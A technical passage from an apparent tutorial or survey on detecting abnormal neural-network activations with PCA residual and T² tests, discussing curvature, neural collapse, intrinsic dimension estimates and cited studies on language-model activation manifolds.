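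The score after a search also needs a different threshold if the user still wants to reject foreign images. Suppose a foreign image has a 10% chance of passing as familiar, and the search tries 60 versions of it, the number that Lindner and colleagues allow in most of their experiments. If the 60 chances were independent, at least one version would pass 99.8% of the time. Versions of one picture are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but the best of 60 scores is still much weaker evidence of familiarity than a single score. The user can avoid this problem by using the original picture's score for detection and the search only to choose a label.

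## Measurements of the shape of activations

Distance from the principal subspace measures abnormality best when normal activation vectors fill that subspace fairly evenly. If the vectors lie along a curve or in separate clusters, they leave parts of the subspace empty, and a new vector in one of those parts is still counted as normal. Measurements of real activations show how far they depart from a flat shape, but provide less evidence about whether that departure harms a detector.

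### The empty middle of a circle

If the activation vectors on the circle from the first section are spread evenly, with radius 1 and the centre at the origin, their two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1/2. One principal component therefore explains only half the variance, and keeping 90% of it requires both components. The centre then has a residual of zero, although it lies at a distance of 1 from every data point.

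The in-subspace distance makes the centre look even more normal. A data point at angle $\theta$ has

$$T^2 = \frac{\cos^2\theta}{1/2}+\frac{\sin^2\theta}{1/2} = 2,$$

while the centre has a $T^2$ of 0, so no threshold accepts the data and rejects the centre. Keeping only one component doesn't help either. The residuals of the data points then range from 0 to 1, and that of the centre is still 0.

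The same limitation applies to any data. Both $Q$ and $T^2$ are convex functions, so their value at a point between two vectors never exceeds the larger of the values at the two ends. If two vectors pass both tests of a single flat model, every vector on the straight line between them also passes, even where there is no normal data, whatever the thresholds and the number of components.

A flat model does better on a short piece of the curve. On an arc of one radian, or about 57°, a straight line explains 98% of the variance and no data point lies more than 0.08 from it. The fit depends on how far the surface bends over the range that the data cover. Even a large gap does no harm if no inputs produce activations inside it.

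### Neural collapse

The best evidence for a flat model comes from classifiers that are trained further after they already label almost every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied three types of convolutional network on seven image collections, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained 480 networks for 300 or 350 passes through the data and chose the most accurate one for each pairing of network type and collection. At intervals during training, they recorded the training images' activation vectors from the penultimate layer.

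Four changes occurred together late in training, which Papyan and colleagues call *neural collapse*:

- The vectors of each class gathered around their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
- The output weights for each class lined up with its mean.
- The network's choice of label came to match the class with the nearest mean.

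When the classes have equal numbers of images, the differences between the class means and the overall mean add up to zero. These $C$ differences, one for each class, therefore span at most $C-1$ dimensions. In a fully collapsed layer with ten classes, nine principal components would describe every training vector exactly.

But the vectors would occupy only ten points in that nine-dimensional subspace, leaving nearly all of it empty. If each class mean lies at distance $\rho$ from the overall mean, the variance along each component is $\rho^2/(C-1)$, and every class mean has a $T^2$ of $C-1$. A point halfway between two class means has a $T^2$ of $(C-2)/2$. With ten classes these values are 9 and 4, so by $T^2$ a vector on the boundary between two classes is more normal than one at the centre of a class. Neural collapse is a good reason to expect short residuals with few components, but it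 also implies that the distance to the nearest class mean describes the normal region better than the subspace does.

Papyan and colleagues obtained this result using the same number of training images for each class, and they measured only the last hidden layer. They date the start of the terminal phase to a training accuracy of 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet. Earlier layers can be far less compact, as in the CIFAR-10 network of Ndiour and colleagues. Even at the layer nearest the output, capturing 99.5% of the variance in that network's activations took 29 components, more than the nine that full collapse would allow.

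Their measurements also cover only training images. The training loss pulls the activation vectors of these images towards their class means but affects the vectors of new images only indirectly, so those may scatter more widely.

In ViT-B/16, the collapse cannot be complete. An arrangement of 1,000 equally spaced class means takes 999 dimensions, and its penultimate layer has 768.

There is also some evidence for flatness outside the terminal phase. In *Principal Component Networks*, Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2020) trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and counted the principal components with a variance above 0.1. A layer of 450 units had just over 40 such components. The count doesn't measure how much variance remains in the other 410 or so directions. If each had a variance just below 0.1, they would hold about 41 in total, while the whole layer can hold at most 112.5 because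 its units' outputs are between 0 and 1.

### Counting dimensions locally

The *intrinsic dimension* of a surface is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although PCA needs two components to represent it. A number of PCA components much larger than the intrinsic dimension is the usual sign that activations lie on a curved surface.

One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each data point, the user measures the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points lie evenly on a $d$-dimensional surface at that scale, the logarithm of $r_2/r_1$ averages $1/d$, which gives the estimate

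$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}.$$

A point's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest on a line, but only 1.7% further away in 40 dimensions. Small irregularities in the spacing can therefore change a high estimate of the dimension considerably.

Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated that the 512-number vectors of a ResNet have an intrinsic dimension of 19, and that those of a face-recognition network have one of 16. They then trained another network to compress the vectors to that many numbers. Compressing the ResNet vectors from 512 numbers to 19 reduced accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories from 83.4% to 77.0%. So 19 curved coordinates hold most of the useful information, but the drop in accuracy means that either the estimate was somewhat low or the compression was imperfect.

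Separate clusters can produce the same gap between intrinsic dimension and number of PCA components as curvature does, so a low intrinsic dimension doesn't prove curvature. Suppose ten classes form small flat discs, each around its own class mean, and the means point in different directions. TwoNN compares neighbours within a disc and estimates a dimension of about 2, but PCA needs at least nine components to cover the means. A separate flat surface for each class would fit these activations.

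The estimated dimension also depends on the number of points and their scale. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the example of a surface stretched so much in one direction that it measures as one-dimensional. If 100 points lie on a strip 10,000 units long and 1 unit wide, neighbours are about 100 units apart along the strip, so its width hardly affects the distances between them.

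This may explain why measured dimension sometimes increases with depth, especially near the input. An ordinary network layer can't raise the dimension of a manifold, because its output is a smooth or piecewise linear function of its input. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* attributes the increase to estimating dimension from a limited set of points. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) notes that all previous studies found estimates that varied between layers. Changes in these estimates can therefore reflect how a layer stretches the data as well as how many coordinates the data need.

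### A curve that counts characters

Language models provide clearer examples of curvature, because researchers can vary one known quantity and see how the activations change. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives words and parts of words as numbered tokens, so it must compute how many characters the current line already contains.

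Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and within them the averages formed a twisting curve, with neighbouring counts next to each other. A single coordinate is enough to specify a position along this curve, although the curve spreads over six dimensions.

They also trained 150 linear classifiers, called probes, one for each character count. Each probe multiplies the activation vector by a list of weights to judge whether the line has that many characters. In a PCA of the 150 lists of weights, six components held 82% of the variance. Unlike the 95%, which describes the activations themselves, this figure describes the directions that distinguish one count from another.

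Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions, and putting all the counts on a straight line would make neighbouring values hard to tell apart. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps them distinguishable without needing 150 dimensions.

The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different count, the model's line-break prediction changed. PCA therefore found a subspace that contains the relevant information, but most of that subspace lies away from the curve.

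A linear formula still predicts the count from the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.985. This shows that good linear prediction doesn't require the activations to lie on a straight line, since a curve can bend in other directions while rising steadily in one.

Averaging first also made the curve easier to find because it removed most of the variation unrelated to line length. PCA on individual vectors ranks directions by their total variation, so a detector might discard components that contain parts of the curve.

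### Straight lines through activation space

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tests whether placing an activation in the empty parts of the subspace disturbs Llama 3.1 8B. It uses curves fitted through the average activations of concepts such as weekdays. The model answers questions like "What day is four days after Monday?", and the days form a loop.

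The experiment works as follows:

1. Choose two concepts, such as Tuesday and Friday, and take the average activation for each.
2. Draw a path between them, either straight or along the fitted curve, and mark 50 points on it.
3. Replace the model's activation at layer 28 with each point in turn, and record the probabilities that the model gives to each answer.
4. Measure how far these probabilities are from a second curve, fitted to the model's natural outputs, and add up the distances along the path.

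Moving along the fitted curve shifted the probability smoothly from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. On straight paths, it jumped between non-adjacent days. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated words exceeded that of any single concept.

The table gives the total deviation from natural outputs for four sets of concepts. The last two columns compare distances between activations with distances between the corresponding outputs, and a correlation of 1 means the two distances are exactly proportional.

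| Concepts | Deviation, fitted curve | Deviation, straight line | Correlation, fitted curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The averages lie in the 64-dimensional principal subspace that the researchers fitted first, and so does any straight line between them. The residual from that subspace is therefore zero along the whole line, even where the outputs become unnatural. The $T^2$ test can't reject the middle of the line unless it also rejects one of the ends.

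The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, starting from a sequence of natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the fitted activation curve explained the resulting path with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24, so the curve still fit better but left about half the variation unexplained. This test makes it less likely that the first result came only from the choice of curve.

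A smaller experiment used a network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The average activations of its image encoder formed a curve that followed the car's position. Points on a straight path between two positions produced pictures in which the car was blurred or ambiguously placed, while points along the curve produced pictures of the car moving smoothly up the hill.

These experiments show that a flat model can accept activations that disrupt the network's output. But the researchers set those activations by hand, so the results don't show how often an ordinary misclassified photograph produces similar ones.

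### Local directions in MANCE

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) looks for curvature in a setting without a known ordering. The method removes information about one concept, such as a person's gender, from activation vectors while trying to preserve everything else. It assumes that edits do less damage if they follow the surface on which natural activations lie.

MANCE finds that surface near a given vector by collecting the nearest natural activation vectors, subtracting their mean and running PCA on them. The leading components approximate the *tangent space*, the flat surface that touches the manifold at that point, like the tangent line to a circle. MANCE sets the number of components from a TwoNN estimate and restricts its edits to the tangent space.

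Avitan and colleagues report the intrinsic dimension of the activations for each of two concepts. They also report the average angle between the single direction that represents a concept over the whole dataset and the direction that represents it near each example. This angle would be zero if the concept had the same direction everywhere.

| Concept | Intrinsic dimension | Angle between global and local directions |
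|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated views) | 34–53 | 76.9–82.6° |
| Gender | 365–461 | 51.8–55.8° |

The sycophancy results are consistent with a curved surface of fairly low dimension, but Avitan and colleagues point out that the angles between the local directions and the global one do not directly estimate curvature. Noise could also produce large angles, even on a flat surface, if the local directions are estimated from too few examples. Two random directions in a 40-dimensional space are about 83° apart on average, on a scale from 0° to 90°.

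The erasure results also complicate the comparison, because sycophancy, which had the larger angles, was easier than gender to remove with a flat method. After Avitan and colleagues removed at most three global directions from every vector, a new nonlinear classifier predicted sycophancy with an average accuracy of 56.3%, hardly better than the 56.0% from always guessing the more common answer. For gender, accuracy was still 14.8 percentage points above always guessing the more common gender.

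Restricting edits to local directions seemed to help overall. Avitan and colleagues compared the full method with a version that could edit in any direction, across 13 language models and three concepts. They allowed each method to reduce the accuracy of predicting other information by at most 3 percentage points. The full method stayed within this limit in 37 of 39 cases, and the unrestricted version in 30. On average, the erased concept was no more predictable than by guessing after the full method, but 9.8 points more predictable than by guessing after the unrestricted version.

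However, the unrestricted version also used one step size for all vectors, whereas MANCE adapts the step to the distance of each vector's neighbours, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison has no version that restricts edits to one global principal subspace, so it doesn't show that a curved model works better than a flat one.

### Small variance, large effect

Even a surface that fits perfectly describes only where activations lie, and a detector of mistakes has to respond to changes that affect the answer. Return to the cat-and-dog example, and suppose the network computes the difference between the cat and dog scores as

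$$s = 2(h_1-2)+10h_3.$$

A positive score $s$ means cat. The vector (3, 1, 0) has a score of 2, so the network labels it a cat. Moving it to (3, 1, −0.25) gives a score of −0.5, and the label changes to dog. The new vector passes both the residual test and the $T^2$ test, because its residual of 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.39 and its $T^2$ is unchanged at 0.25.

Suppose the output layer ignores the third number, so that $s = 2(h_1-2)$. Vector B, at (3, 1, 1), has the same score as (3, 1, 0), even though its residual of 1 is well above the threshold. Flagging B would be a false alarm if the original label was right.

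Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. With ten classes and 512 numbers in the penultimate layer, these differences depend on at most nine directions, so changes in at least 503 directions have no effect on the probabilities. A network with more classes than numbers in its penultimate layer, such as ViT-B/16, may have no such directions.

*Manifold Steering* describes a similar limit for the language model. Small changes to the activation can alter the relative probabilities of the seven days of the week in at most six independent ways. Changes in any other direction leave those probabilities the same to first order, however much natural activations vary along it.

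Whether an effect matters also depends on which output the user cares about. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the character-count subspace from Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, its predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. A residual in those directions would therefore matter much more for formatting text than for choosing words.

Waleffe and Rekatsinas give a reason to ignore directions of low variance. They measured the inputs to the first fully connected layer of a CIFAR-10 network, where each input is a vector of 8,192 numbers. After two passes through the training data, about 50 components had a variance above 0.1, and the network had already reached 70% accuracy on test images. By the fifth pass there were about 200 such components, but accuracy peaked at only 75%. They conjecture that the directions added after the second pass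 mostly represent noise.

They then projected the weights of several networks onto the leading components and continued training. On ImageNet, VGG-19's accuracy fell from 70.99% to 70.27% with about a fifth of its original weights. The accuracy of a wider version of ResNet-50 rose from 77.52% to 77.64% with about two thirds. These networks evidently did not need all their original directions. But the continued training could have moved useful information into the remaining directions, so the result doesn't show that the discarded directions had no influence on the original networks' answers.

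Avitan and colleagues are more cautious about thin directions, warning that reducing these directions too strongly may hide remaining information about a concept. In their edits, they still favour directions with more local variation, because the tangent space is a more reliable approximation along those directions.

### Replacing the single flat surface

Several models avoid at least some of these problems, at the price of more data or more information about the examples.

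| Model | What it can repair | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One subspace per class | Gaps between classes | Class labels, and many more examples per class than components |
| Union of subspaces | Gaps between clusters, including those within a class | Enough examples for each piece, and a way to choose the pieces |
| Local PCA | Gaps and gradual bends | A dense set of stored reference vectors |
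| Spline | Bends along a known coordinate | Examples labelled with that coordinate |
| Autoencoder | Bends of unknown shape | A large training set, and held-out examples to choose its settings |

A subspace for each class can work even on the circle, if each class covers only part of it. Suppose four classes each occupy a quarter of the circle, and a straight line is fitted to each class. No point lies more than 0.2 from its own class's line, while the centre of the circle lies 0.9 from all four lines. The user still needs the $T^2$ test to reject points far along a line. If one class covered the whole circle, its subspace would again include the empty centre.

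A union of subspaces consists of several flat pieces, and the detector measures a vector's distance to the nearest one. A class can therefore have several clusters, such as cats seen from the front and from the side. But if the detector uses the nearest piece of any class, it accepts a normal cat vector that the output layer labels as a dog. Comparing the vector only with the pieces of its predicted class avoids this.

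*Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (Yamaç, Duman and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory in which the pieces can be curved. A point can then have more than one nearest point on a piece, which can't happen with a flat surface. In one of the paper's examples, a point on the vertical axis higher than 1/2 has two nearest points on the curve $y=x^2$, one on each side. A detector can still use the distance, since it is the same to both, but a training loss that pulls the vector towards the curve has no single direction to pull it in.

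Local PCA follows a bend by fitting a new flat surface around each input. The fitted surface extends beyond the neighbours used to fit it, so a detector also has to check how far away the neighbours are. As a related safeguard, MANCE limits each step to a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours.

The main difficulty is finding neighbours that are close enough. Avitan and colleagues used 7,200 training vectors for each language-model case. A grid of 7,200 points in 34 dimensions would have only about 1.3 points per axis. Neighbourhoods in such data may extend over much of the surface, in which case PCA on them is hardly local. MANCE is also slow. In one test it took about eight minutes, about half of which was spent on the local decompositions, while a method that removes concept information with a single linear operation took four seconds.

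Splines need much less data, because the user specifies which examples are neighbours. Seven averages are enough to fit a loop through the weekdays, and *Manifold Steering* also fits a two-dimensional sheet to 25 positions on a grid. For photographs, an object's angle of rotation could serve as the coordinate. But breed, lighting and background have no single natural order, and Gurnee and colleagues say this approach becomes difficult for concepts without a clear set of coordinates.

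An autoencoder does not need such labels. With only linear layers and a squared-error loss, the best autoencoder finds the same subspace as PCA, and nonlinear layers allow the surface to curve. But training only reduces the reconstruction error on the training examples, so if those examples lie on a circle, the autoencoder may also reconstruct points in the empty centre accurately.

Replacing PCA's flat surface with a curved one has improved detection only slightly in experiments so far. Shin and Kim found that PCA and ordinary autoencoders were almost equally good at catching a classifier's mistakes, and most of kernel PCA's advantage on foreign images came from rescaling the vectors. Neither comparison measured how many faulty inputs lie in regions that the flat model accepts but a curved one would reject. If few do, a more accurate surface can't improve detection much.
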